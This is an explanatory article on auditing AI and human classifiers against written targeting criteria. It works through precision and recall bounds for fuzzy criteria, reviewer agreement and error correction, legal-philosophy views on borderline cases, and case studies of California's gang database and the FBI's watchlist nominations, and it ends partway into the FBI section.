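# Auditing AI classifiers against written targeting criteria

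## What an audit of a classifier has to compare

A classifier is a procedure that gives each case a label, such as "investigate" or "leave alone". Governments, armies and companies use classifiers to select people, places or items for action, such as welfare claimants to investigate for fraud, research grants to cancel, or documents that one side in a lawsuit must hand to the other. The organisation normally starts from targeting criteria, the written rules that describe who or what qualifies. Officials used to apply these rules file by file, but many organisations now use a learned classifier, a model that assigns labels using patterns learned from data. Some are statistical models trained on past decisions. Others are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, which take the criteria in a written instruction called a prompt and return a label.

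An auditor of such a system checks whether its labels match the criteria. This is hard because criteria often contain words that careful readers interpret differently, and because the auditor usually cannot tell from the model why it gave a case a particular label.

### Five things that can come apart

An invented example shows how a classifier's labels can depart from a written rule. A benefits office adopts the written criteria "investigate close associates of anyone convicted of benefit fraud". The officials who drafted the criteria had a particular reading, or specific interpretation, in mind. They took "close associates" to mean people who share a household or a business with the convicted person. The office then trains a classifier on ten years of old files, using the caseworkers' decisions as training labels. The caseworkers were in a hurry and had flagged almost anyone registered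 at the same address. The model learns its own pattern from the files, perhaps a shared postcode combined with a recent change of bank account. The labels it issues can depart further from the rule because somebody had to choose the score above which a claimant is flagged, and because some new files lack a postcode.

The written criteria, the intended reading, the training labels, the learned pattern and the issued labels make ten possible pairs, and an audit may compare any of them. The easiest comparison is between issued labels and old caseworker decisions, since both are already in a database. A good score on this comparison shows that the model reproduces the caseworkers' habits, but it doesn't show whether the caseworkers followed the criteria. When qualifying cases are rare, caseworkers can label most files correctly and still miss every qualifying case. If 2 files in every 100 meet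 the criteria and the caseworkers missed both, their labels are still right on 98 files, but a model that copies them perfectly will never find a qualifying claimant.

Social scientists have long worked on a similar problem, because they too measure things that have no agreed definition. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a scheme from political science with four levels: a "background concept" with all its meanings, a "systematized concept" that fixes one explicit definition, the instruments that apply the definition, and the measurements that result. People with no technical training can debate what a term should mean, as long as that question is kept separate from whether the instrument works.

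Definitions of the same ordinary word can differ widely. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four rulebooks that researchers use to label reports of protests. The rulebook for ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence, requires at least three participants and excludes events where the protesters are violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, sets no minimum size and includes violent protesters. The correct label for a report that "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" therefore depends on the rulebook, and none of the four is wrong.

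Halterman and Keith distinguish labelling errors caused by an incomplete definition from those caused by misapplying a complete one. Human labellers used to expose incomplete definitions by asking questions, such as whether a labour strike counts. An LLM will return a plausible label even if nobody has settled the question. In Halterman and Keith's simulations, a more accurate model did not remove the bias introduced by an incomplete definition. Their analysis covers only tasks that have one correct answer once the definition is complete, and many targeting criteria never become complete enough to give one.

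Putting the full criteria into a prompt also doesn't guarantee that the model applies them. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) gave two small open models a rulebook for classifying violence in Pakistan, then paired each category's name with another category's definition. The models did worse, which suggests that they had relied on the familiar names. Halterman and Keith expected newer models to surpass these results. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) found that models relied heavily on the definitions in the prompt and performed worse when those definitions were wrong. An auditor therefore has to test the particular model in use.

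### Three sources of doubt about a label

Someone who has read the whole file may still be unsure of the label, and the remedy depends on the reason. "Close associate" has an unclear boundary. It includes a spouse and excludes a stranger, but a former flatmate is a borderline case. Applying a rule such as "cancel contracts that are not essential" requires a judgement about what the organisation ought to value, and two informed officials can disagree without either having misread anything. "Lived at the address on 1 March" is clear, but the file may hold no evidence from that month.

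"Close associate" and "essential" are fuzzy criteria, meaning that some cases have more than one reasonable answer. A borderline case meets the criterion on one reasonable reading and fails it on another. The question about 1 March, by contrast, has one right answer, which nobody in the office knows.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) make nearly the same distinctions in *Data Annotation as Measurement*. They reviewed 132 publications on the quality of annotation (attaching labels to data) and interviewed ten people who had done it. They use "ambiguity" for cases where the instructions aren't detailed enough to determine the label, "subjectivity" for cases where the label depends on the labeller's values or beliefs, and "impossibility" for cases where the data don't contain enough information. They also include plain mistakes and cases where the wrong sort of person did the labelling.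 *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) makes a similar division and uses slurs as an example of missing evidence. Whether a slur is hate speech can depend on who wrote it, which may not be clear from the text alone.

Better drafting can narrow an unclear boundary, but when a document is missing, the office needs more data or an "unknown" label. With a term like "essential", the organisation can write down the values it wants applied, or at least name the person whose judgement counts. Disagreement can also be blamed on the wrong cause. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated low agreement as carelessness, rejected the work and refused to pay for it, although disagreement on that scale was more probably due to vague instructions or too little data.

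### Secret models and models nobody can read

A model is opaque when an auditor cannot see the reasons for its outputs, either because the owner keeps the model secret or because nobody understands how it works. A table that adds three points for a missed appointment is easy to follow, so it is opaque only if the agency keeps it secret, and publishing it would fix that. Anyone can download an open-weight LLM, but reading the billions of numbers that determine its output does not reveal the rule it applies. Some systems are opaque for both reasons, and publishing them would still leave auditors unable to tell how they work.

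What an auditor can compare depends heavily on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several grades. With black-box access, the auditor submits inputs and sees outputs, which is enough to collect labels. With white-box access, the auditor can study the model's internal numbers and retrain it, which makes it possible to investigate the learned pattern. Outside-the-box access, as the paper calls it, covers documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. An auditor needs material of this sort to learn the training labels or the intended reading.

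Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing alone is too weak, since nobody can try every possible input and the findings depend on which inputs the auditor thought to try. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum, arguing that queries produce concrete evidence about the system under audit. The two positions are compatible, since an auditor can insist on the right to query a system and still need more access than that.

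### Precision, recall and the base rate

Once an auditor has labels to compare, the comparison needs numbers. Suppose that a classifier screens 10,000 people, of whom 200 meet the criterion. It flags 300 people, 150 of them correctly. (The figures are invented.)

| | Meet the criterion | Do not meet it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,650 | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

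The base rate is the share of the whole population that meets the criterion, here 200 of 10,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that meet the criterion: 150 of 300, or 50%. Recall is the share of cases meeting the criterion that the classifier flagged: 150 of 200, or 75%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when the base rate is this low, because a rule that flagged nobody would label 9,800 people correctly, the same number as the classifier.

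Precision also shifts with the base rate. Suppose the classifier still catches 75% of the people who qualify and still wrongly flags about 1.5% of those who do not, but is used in a town where 2,000 of 10,000 people qualify. Precision rises from 50% to about 92%. An auditor who does not know both base rates can infer little about precision in one population from a figure measured in another.

An auditor who checks only the 300 flagged files will find that half are right but learn nothing about recall. Those files would look the same whether the other 9,700 people included no qualifying people (recall of 100%), 50 (75%) or 850 (15%). To estimate recall, the auditor also has to sample the people the classifier did not flag, and the sample has to be large. If 50 of the 9,700 qualify, a random sample of 200 will contain about one of them on average, and a little over a third of such samples will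 contain none.

Each of these figures also requires a reference label, the answer the audit treats as correct, for every person counted. When a criterion is fuzzy, the reference label depends on the interpretation of the criterion, so the auditor gets a range for precision and a range for recall. The auditor can sometimes calculate bounds on these ranges.

### How to measure agreement between reviewers

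Reference labels usually come from people, and a common way to check the labels is to have two people label the same cases. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 files. Each flags 20, and 10 files appear on both lists. Together they flag 30 different files, so their overlap (the Jaccard index) is 10 divided by 30, or 33%. They also agree about the 70 files that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 80%. A reader who saw only the overlap would think the reviewers agreed much less than a reader who saw only the raw agreement.

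Some of that 80% would arise by luck. Kappa is a measure that removes it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa, the usual version, defines chance agreement as the agreement expected if each reviewer flagged files at random at their own actual rate. Two reviewers who each flag 20% of files would then both flag a given file 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both pass it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so chance agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 80% of files, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

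A chance-corrected score depends on how chance is defined and on the mix of files, and the score alone shows neither. Researchers define chance in several ways. One definition in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, assumes that each reviewer tosses a fair coin, which gives 0.60 for the same 100 files. Adding 900 files so plainly irrelevant that neither reviewer flags any of them leaves overlap at 33% but raises raw agreement to 98% and Cohen's kappa to 0.49, even though the reviewers agree no better than before on the files they found difficult.

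High agreement does not make the labels right, either. Harvey and colleagues warn that labellers can all misread the concept in the same way. Two caseworkers from the invented benefits office, both used to treating a shared address as proof of close association, could reach a kappa of 1. Giving one reviewer the same files again after some time may help to separate slips from settled differences of judgement. According to a count that Harvey and colleagues cite, only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language-processing research report doing this.

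### Whether a label captures what it claims to

The two caseworkers have a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea from the social sciences to the study of automated decisions. A construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as a person's risk of reoffending or need for medical care. Organisations have to infer it from a proxy, a measurable feature or label that stands in for what the criterion names.

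A classifier can score well against a proxy that misrepresents what it is meant to measure. COMPAS, a tool used in the US justice system to score defendants' risk of reoffending, counts any new arrest within two years as reoffending, which includes false arrests and misses crimes that led to no arrest. Some US health programmes tried to find the patients with the greatest care needs by using models that predicted the cost of care, but patients with poor access to care have lower bills for the same illness. Jacobs and Wallach cite an analysis of one such model by Obermeyer and colleagues, in which only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black, although racial disparities in health would suggest a much higher share. Such a model could predict costs perfectly, and so match reference labels based on costs, but still miss sicker patients.

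Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree and list seven aspects of it. An auditor can use several of these to ask whether the measure covers everything the concept includes, whether it tracks something it should not, such as race, and whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing. They warn that two risk scores that both rely on arrests will tend to agree, which gives a false sense of security. Where people dispute the concept itself, Jacobs and Wallach ask the organisation at least to state which understanding it is measuring. For a fuzzy targeting criterion, that means writing down the intended reading.

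### The kinds of evidence

Auditors rarely see the criteria, the intended reading, the training labels, the learned pattern and the issued labels together. Most work from whichever of these the organisation has disclosed or a court has forced it to disclose, so the questions they can answer vary. They often use documentary review, which means checking labels or a system by reading records such as case files, prompts, manuals and logs.

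| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | How much can anyone know about error rates when the criterion has several readings? |
| Official audits of case files and technical documents | Do the records support the labels, and did the organisation follow its own rules? |
| Court and press records | What instructions did the model get, and what became of particular cases? |
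| Repeat review by experts | How often do qualified people give the same item the same label? |
| Tests that change the rule or the case | Does the label change when a relevant fact or the criterion changes, and only then? |
| Inspection of the model's inside | Which features of a case does the model use to reach its label? |
| A deployed system opened to outsiders | How do the training labels, the model and its output fit together in one real system? |
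| Testimony about secret systems | What criteria and checks do insiders describe? |

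## What can be proved about labels when the criterion is fuzzy

When a criterion is fuzzy, the meaning of a range for precision or recall depends on whether a borderline case has a correct label at all, an older question in legal philosophy.

### Clear cases and a disputed margin

The standard example of a fuzzy criterion is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but people can argue about bicycles, roller skates and a child's electric toy car. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this uncertainty about what general words cover "open texture" in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that general words are useful because people agree about the familiar cases. In other cases, there are reasons for and against using the word, and no convention settles the matter. Canons of interpretation can't remove the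 uncertainty, because they use general words too. Whoever applies the rule has to decide whether the new case resembles the clear ones closely enough in the respects that matter. Hart regarded this as a choice that people can defend with reasons.

Hart did not think that better drafting could remove the margin. Drafters cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they missed. A council that bans vehicles has chosen quiet over cars, but it has never weighed quiet against the pleasure of children in toy cars. It could list the features that make something a vehicle and apply the list mechanically. Hart accepted that this would make the rule more predictable, but it would also commit the council to decisions it might reject on seeing the case. A learned classifier also labels kinds of cases that nobody foresaw, so it commits its owner in the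 same way, though less visibly.

Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, doubted that a rule's wording settled even the clear cases. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but it is far from obvious that the ban should cover it. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes Hart as defending a core of clear applications and Fuller as insisting that a rule's language could never determine an outcome by itself. Even auditors who don't go as far as Fuller should let reviewers mark a case as borderline when the rule's plain words cover it but its purpose does not.

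### Whether a borderline label can be wrong

According to Hart, a borderline case has no correct label until someone with authority chooses one. Ronald Dworkin disagreed. He held that judges should look for the answer that best fits and justifies the existing law, and that such an answer almost always exists, even when competent lawyers cannot agree on it. Some philosophers of language, including Timothy Williamson, defend epistemicism, the view that a vague word has an exact boundary but nobody can know where it is.

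Suppose the invented benefits office's classifier flags a claimant's former flatmate as a "close associate". A follower of Hart cannot call this label an error. The auditor can report that the classifier settled a question the officials had left open, and can check whether it labelled other former flatmates the same way. If the office later rules former flatmates out, the label conflicts with the ruling, and the office has to decide whether to reopen old cases. For a follower of Dworkin, the label was right or wrong on the day the classifier issued it. The auditor can argue for either answer from the purpose of the benefit rules, and the office's later ruling could itself be mistaken. An epistemicist also thinks the label was right or wrong, but doubts that any argument could establish which.

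The dispute has a limited effect on the arithmetic. All these philosophers can agree that a total stranger is not a close associate, so a classifier that flags one has made an error. They can also agree on the highest and lowest values that precision could take. Dworkin and the epistemicists would add that the true figure lies between these bounds, whereas Hart would deny that there is a single true figure before the office has ruled.

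### When reviewers may accept more than one answer

Most audits hide borderline cases because they make each reviewer choose one label per file. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, worked out what this practice loses. They studied LLM judges, which are language models that rate another AI system's outputs in place of human raters. Developers normally choose a judge by comparing its ratings with human ones. An auditor with too many files to read might also use a judge, and would face the same problem in choosing one.

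Guerdan and colleagues compare two ways of collecting ratings. In forced choice, the rater must pick one option. In the other, the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply, and these form a "response set".

Suppose raters must classify a comment as toxic or not, and 20% think only "yes" is acceptable, 50% think only "no" is, and 30% would accept both. If the last group splits evenly when forced to choose, the result is 35% "yes" and 65% "no". If the same raters had marked every acceptable answer, 50% would have marked "yes" and 80% "no". An analyst who has only the 35–65 split cannot recover these figures, because the split would be the same if 35% accepted only "yes" and 65% accepted only "no", or if 70% accepted both and 30% accepted only "no".

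Guerdan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under their model of how raters behave, forced choices determine the response sets if and only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that raters have instructions for what to do when several answers seem right. Otherwise, infinitely many patterns of response sets fit the same forced choices. The fix can be as simple as adding a "maybe" option and instructing raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

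They want response sets so that the organisation using the ratings can decide how to treat borderline cases, which is close to Hart's point about choice. A website may want to remove any comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading, while a benefits office may want to leave a claimant alone unless the criteria clearly apply. Under forced choice, each rater makes this decision privately, and perhaps differently from other raters.

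Forced choice can also make a worse judge look better. For example, the website might have 100 comments, of which 10 are clearly toxic, 60 are clearly harmless and 30 are borderline. It wants to remove the borderline ones. Human raters would accept either label for those 30 but mark them all "harmless" when forced to choose. Judge A returns "harmless" as the only acceptable label for all 30 and gets 5 of the clear comments wrong. Judge B gets every clear comment right and marks both labels as acceptable for the other 30, but returns "toxic" when forced to choose. Judge A matches the forced human labels on 95 comments and Judge B matches them on 70. Yet if the website applies its policy to the response sets, Judge A leads to the right decision on 65 comments and Judge B on all 100.

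To see whether this could happen with real models, Guerdan and colleagues built 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They used eight commercial LLMs as judges and queried each ten times per item under both ways of collecting ratings. Existing datasets contain only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate the human response sets. They varied the probability that a person who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, over a range based on the models' behaviour. On a task about the fluency of summaries, estimates of this probability ranged from 0.1 for one model to 0.53 for another.

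On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight models and Mistral Small seventh by agreement with forced human labels. Measured against the simulated response sets, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions to keep or remove comments were 30% less consistent with the human ones. In the published conference version, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine models and reported a largest loss of 31%. In one analysis, raising the assumed probability from 0 to 0.05 also doubled the estimated share of a system's outputs that were toxic.

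These results show how badly the usual method can go wrong, but not how often it does. The ranking on the toxicity task reversed only when the assumed probability reached about 0.3, and at zero Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best choice. No human rater supplied a response set, so the true value for people is unknown. On another task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, choosing a judge by Cohen's kappa caused no loss. An organisation can measure this probability from a small sample. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items was enough to choose judges almost as well as having response sets for every item.

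### Bounds on precision

An auditor can apply the same idea by letting reviewers mark each case as clearly fitting the criteria, clearly failing them or borderline. Suppose reviewers read 400 randomly drawn flagged cases and decide that 300 clearly fit, 40 clearly fail and 60 are borderline. Precision is 75% (300 ÷ 400) if every borderline case fails and 90% (360 ÷ 400) if every one fits. The gap of 15 percentage points equals the share of borderline cases (60 ÷ 400).

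Economists use the same calculation for missing data in partial identification, the study of what can be learned about a quantity from data that do not determine its exact value. If some people in a survey do not report whether they have a job, an analyst can bound the employment rate by assuming first that none of them works and then that all of them do. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces this approach to work by Charles Manski in 1989 and notes that the width of the bound equals the share of outcomes that are missing. A survey respondent either has a job or does not, whereas Hart would deny that a borderline case has an answer to discover, but this difference does not change the bounds.

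Both ends of the range are estimates from a sample, so each has a margin of error. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, assuming that larger samples contain the same proportions of clear and borderline cases.

| Flagged cases reviewed | Precision if all borderline cases fail | Precision if all borderline cases fit | Lowest to highest plausible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 70.8% to 79.2% | 87.1% to 92.9% | 22.2 points |
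| 4,000 | 73.7% to 76.3% | 89.1% to 90.9% | 17.3 points |
| 40,000 | 74.6% to 75.4% | 89.7% to 90.3% | 15.7 points |

Reviewing a hundred times as many files cuts each margin of error to a tenth but does not narrow the 15-point gap. Even an auditor who read every flagged file would still have a range from 75% to 90%. In general, larger samples reduce sampling error but do not help with identification problems, which require a different kind of data (Francesca Molinari, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, 2020). In this audit, the missing information is a ruling on what the criterion means, which only the organisation can supply.

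A ruling on some of the borderline cases narrows the range in proportion to the number of cases it covers. Suppose 35 of the 60 borderline cases are former flatmates and the other 25 are landlords. If the office rules that flatmates count as close associates, the lower bound rises to 335 ÷ 400, or about 84%, and the upper bound stays at 90%. If it rules that they don't, the range runs from 75% to about 81%. An auditor can therefore group the borderline cases by the question that needs a ruling and ask the office about the most common question first.

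The auditor may also be able to narrow the range without a ruling. The bounds of 75% and 90% come from assuming that one reasonable reading excludes all 60 cases and another includes them all. If the office can show that every defensible reading covers exactly one of the two groups, precision must be about 84% or about 81%. This narrower result is only as reliable as the claim about which readings are defensible, and the office has an interest in making that claim, so a careful auditor also reports the wide range.

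Even a wide range of possible precision is sometimes enough to show whether the office kept its promise. On every reading of "close associate", the office has kept a promise of at least 70% precision, even allowing for sampling error, and has broken a promise of 95%. The verdict depends on what the term means only if the target was in between, such as 80%. Contradictory labels can also prove an error without a ruling on the term's meaning. If the classifier gives different labels to two files that no reading could separate, at least one label is wrong.

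### Bounds on recall

Recall is harder to bound, because the cases that the classifier left alone include borderline ones as well. Suppose the 400 files came from 4,000 flagged people in a population of 100,000. The auditor also samples 1,000 of the 96,000 people whom the classifier did not flag, and reviewers find 10 who clearly fit and 20 who are borderline. Scaling up both samples gives these estimates:

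| | Clearly fit | Borderline |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (4,000) | 3,000 | 600 |
| Not flagged (96,000) | 960 | 1,920 |

On a strict reading that excludes every borderline case, recall is 3,000 ÷ 3,960, or about 76%. On a broad reading that includes them all, it is 3,600 ÷ 6,480, or about 56%. The broad reading raises precision from 75% to 90% but lowers recall, because the classifier missed most of the borderline people.

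An organisation that wants a flattering report could pair the 90% precision with the 76% recall, although the two figures rest on opposite readings of the criterion. It could even count borderline people as fitting when the classifier flagged them and as not fitting when it did not. This would raise recall to about 79%, but it would use the classifier's output to define the criterion. An audit can prevent this by reporting precision and recall together for each reading.

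### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

The bounds so far assume that reviewers recognise clear cases. But reviewers make mistakes, and experts who check the same items often disagree. The most worrying mistake in an audit of flagged cases is agreeing too readily with the machine. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether chatbots recommend products that do not exist, acknowledges a risk of this kind because the form its human labellers filled in displayed the LLM judge's verdict, which pulled their answers towards it.

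If the auditor knows how often reviewers go wrong, a formula from medicine can correct the result. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave the adjustment. In an audit, the reviewer takes the place of the medical test and a correct label takes the place of the disease. Sensitivity is then the share of right labels that reviewers confirm, and specificity is the share of wrong labels that they reject. The corrected estimate is:

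true precision = (confirmed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose reviewers confirm every correct label but also confirm half of the wrong ones, so their sensitivity is 1 and their specificity is 0.5. If they confirm 90% of the labels they check, true precision is (0.9 + 0.5 − 1) ÷ (1 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 80%. As a check, if 80 of 100 labels are correct, reviewers confirm all 80 plus 10 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 90.

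The formula comes from rearranging this forward calculation, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain. The confirmed share is the right labels that reviewers confirm plus the wrong labels that they fail to reject:

confirmed share = sensitivity × true precision + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true precision)

Solving for true precision gives the correction. It cannot be used when reviewers confirm wrong labels as often as right ones, because the confirmed share is then the same whatever the true precision, and the formula divides by zero. It can also return impossible values. Reviewers with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.5 will, on average, confirm at least half of any batch, so a confirmed share of 40% gives a negative precision. This means that the assumed error rates do not fit the files or that the sample is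 too small for a stable estimate.

The correction also increases uncertainty. With these error rates the formula divides by 0.5, which doubles the margin of error. For 400 files and a confirmed share of 90%, the 95% interval widens from about 3 points either side to about 6, even if the auditor knows the error rates exactly. Usually the auditor has to estimate them by giving reviewers some files whose correct label is already known. If the specificity of 0.5 came from 40 files with known wrong labels, Edwards and colleagues' variance formula puts the corrected precision between about 71% and 89%. Reading 4,000 flagged files instead of 400 would narrow this only to about 74% to 86%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 40 files, so the auditor would do better to find more files with known wrong labels.

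Edwards and colleagues' example shows how much can depend on a few known answers. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate study, one of 32 people without HIV had tested positive on such a test. Correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimated share with HIV to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

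Researchers now apply the same correction to LLM judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it, using human-labelled examples to estimate the judge's error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected result becomes unstable when the judge is only slightly better than chance. A similar problem arose in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, which had only three examples of invented titles for one film catalogue. Three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero.

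Reviewers' error rates also depend on how hard the files are. *From Alarms to Probabilities* applied the correction to people who checked alarms from industrial machinery. In a blind test on hard cases, reviewers wrongly confirmed 58% of the false alarms. For groups of alarms with easily recognised sounds, the study assumed a rate of 5% to 10%. It therefore corrected each group separately, using a range of error rates for each. An auditor who measures reviewers' error rates on easy files and applies them to hard ones will overestimate precision.

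Correcting for reviewers' mistakes still leaves a gap between the strict and broad readings, and can widen it. In the audit of 400 files, reviewers confirmed 75% of the labels on the strict reading and 90% on the broad one. If their only mistake was to confirm half of the bad labels on each reading, the corrected figures are 50% and 80%, so the gap grows from 15 points to 30. The auditor also needs to settle on a reading before measuring the error rates, since nobody can count how often reviewers misjudge former flatmates until someone decides whether former flatmates qualify. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains the methods medical researchers use for tests that lack a perfect comparison, but these methods still assume that each patient or animal either has the disease or does not.

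### Many patterns fit the same sample

Even if the office has ruled on every borderline case, the reviewers have made no mistakes, and the classifier's labels match the reference labels on all 400 files, the auditor has not shown that the classifier learned the criterion, because a finite set of cases always fits more than one rule. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination.

Hart illustrated the difficulty of learning a rule from examples with a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son to copy him. From this one example, the boy could conclude that he must use the same hand, remove the hat slowly, or put it under the seat. He picks the right lesson because he already knows what adults care about in a church. A model trained on old files also learns from examples, but an auditor cannot assume that it relies on the details the caseworkers considered important.

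If each file records 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations of facts. An audit of 400 files covers at most 400 of them. A rule could assign either label to each of the more than one million remaining combinations without contradicting the audit.

Most of those rules are absurd, but a few plausible ones can cause trouble. Suppose all 400 files come from a rural district where everyone who shares a postcode with a convicted person also shares a house with them. A classifier that flags shared households and one that flags shared postcodes would give every file the same label. If the office then extends the system to a city where one postcode covers a block of forty flats, the postcode classifier will also flag convicted people's neighbours.

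Random sampling offers some protection. If two patterns specified in advance agree on all 400 cases in a random sample of the whole population, the auditor can be about 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.75% of that population. In a population of 100,000, that could still mean up to 750 people. This bound covers only the population sampled, so it no longer applies when the office moves to a new city or claimants' circumstances change. A sample of only flagged cases gives no such bound for the people the classifier did not flag.

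In the same way, a set of rulings can fit more than one reading of the criterion. If the office ruled on all 60 borderline files without giving reasons, its rulings could fit both a reading based on shared money and one based on daily contact. The two readings would give different labels to a claimant who lent money to a cousin abroad. Written reasons narrow the choice by showing which facts mattered, although Hart would expect new cases to expose gaps in the reasons too. To tell two patterns or two readings apart, an auditor needs cases where they give different labels. A random sample may contain none, so the auditor often has to search for such cases or construct them.

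## Official audits of case files and technical documents

Government auditors usually take labels that an agency has already issued and look in its files for the evidence behind them. They rarely construct test cases. Two American audits, one of a gang database and one of a terrorist watchlist, show how much this method can establish when people rather than a model applied the criteria.

### California's gang database

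CalGang is a shared database in which Californian police forces and sheriffs' offices record suspected gang members, whether or not a court has convicted them of anything. In November 2015 it covered more than 150,000 people. Under its written policy, an agency could generally add someone as a gang member only if the person met at least two of ten criteria, such as having gang tattoos or associating with known members. Admitting membership in a jail intake interview was enough alone. Agencies had to keep documents supporting each entry and delete a person's record after five years unless they had recorded a new criterion.

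The California State Auditor (2016), in *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System*, selected 100 people in the database, 25 from each of four agencies: the police in Los Angeles and Santa Ana, and the sheriffs' offices of Santa Clara and Sonoma counties. Officers had entered 563 criteria for including these people. The auditors checked each one against source documents such as field notes, arrest reports and interview records, and found that 131 (23%) lacked adequate support. People with enough other supported criteria still qualified, but 13 of the 100 had too little support to be in the database.

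| Criterion (shortened) | Entries reviewed | Without adequate support |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted being a gang member | 136 | 31 |
| Has gang tattoos | 104 | 16 |
| Seen with documented gang members | 98 | 28 |
| Arrested for an offence consistent with gang activity | 70 | 29 |
| Seen frequenting gang areas | 63 | 6 |
| Admitted membership in a jail interview | 35 | 3 |
| Seen in gang dress | 33 | 7 |
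| Seen displaying gang signs | 12 | 3 |
| Identified by a reliable informant | 11 | 8 |
| Identified by an untested informant | 1 | 0 |

These failures are striking because the auditors' standard was lenient. They rejected an entry about a tattoo or a jacket only if the documents contained no statement from an officer that it was gang-related. For "gang areas", they accepted the administrators' knowledge of the neighbourhood even when the officer had recorded nothing, which may help explain why so few of those entries failed.

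Some files contradicted the database. Sonoma had entered one man partly because he had supposedly admitted gang membership in a jail interview. According to the interview record, he said he was not currently a member and asked not to be housed with that gang. The only criterion with any support was that he associated with gang members, because an officer had seen him in the garage of a house that a documented member had just left.

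In 9 of the 29 entries that did not support the arrest criterion, the auditors could not find that the person had been arrested for anything. In the other 20, the person had been arrested for a common offence such as drug possession or violating probation. CalGang's policy did not define which offences were "consistent with usual gang activity", so the auditors used a list from the state's Penal Code. Sonoma's administrator objected that some offences not on the list were common among gang members, and argued that "possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime". The auditors replied that this assumed the person was a gang member, which the arrest was supposed to help establish.

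These 20 entries are borderline if Sonoma's broad reading is reasonable. Accepting all of them would reduce the unsupported entries from 131 to 111, or from 23% to 20%, so the dispute over this criterion accounts for only a small part of the overall failure rate.

The rate also varied by agency. Seven of the 25 people sampled from Sonoma lacked adequate support, compared with one from Santa Clara. The auditors gave each agency the same weight regardless of size, so 13% is not an estimate for all 150,000 people. The audit could not measure recall, because everyone in the sample was already in the database.

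Some errors were visible without opening a case file. A computer search of the whole database found 42 people whose recorded birth dates made them less than a year old when an agency added them. The reasons recorded for adding 28 of them included admitting to being a gang member. Another 628 people had deletion dates beyond the five-year limit, including 257 whose records would have stayed in the database for more than a century. This kind of search can find mistakes in a record, but a wrong birth date does not show whether the person belongs to a gang.

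CalGang already had internal audits, but the regional agencies that administered it checked their own records. Its board had asked each agency to review 30 records a year and report the results orally at a meeting. In Sonoma, the sergeant responsible for auditing the region's records said he had entered about 95% of his own agency's records.

During the audit, agencies deleted some of the entries the auditors had challenged. Los Angeles, Santa Ana and Santa Clara accepted the recommendations, while Sonoma disputed the findings and the standards behind them. The California State Auditor recommended reviewing every record by September 2019 and asked the legislature to put the state's Department of Justice in charge. In 2017 the legislature passed Assembly Bill 90, which gave the department that role and required it to write public regulations for gang databases.

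### The FBI's watchlist nominations

The FBI used a much clearer rule to decide whom to nominate for the US government's terrorist watchlist. Its agents had to nominate everyone under an international terrorism investigation, even a preliminary one, and every suspect in a full domestic terrorism investigation. When a case closed, they generally had to remove the person. For most names, an auditor could therefore check the label against the status of an investigation, without interpreting tattoos or friendships.

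For *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General examined 216 investigations that field offices in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis had opened or closed between late 2005 and early 2008. The auditors read the paper case files and compared them with records at each office that processed a nomination. They also interviewed agents to find out why names were missing or late.

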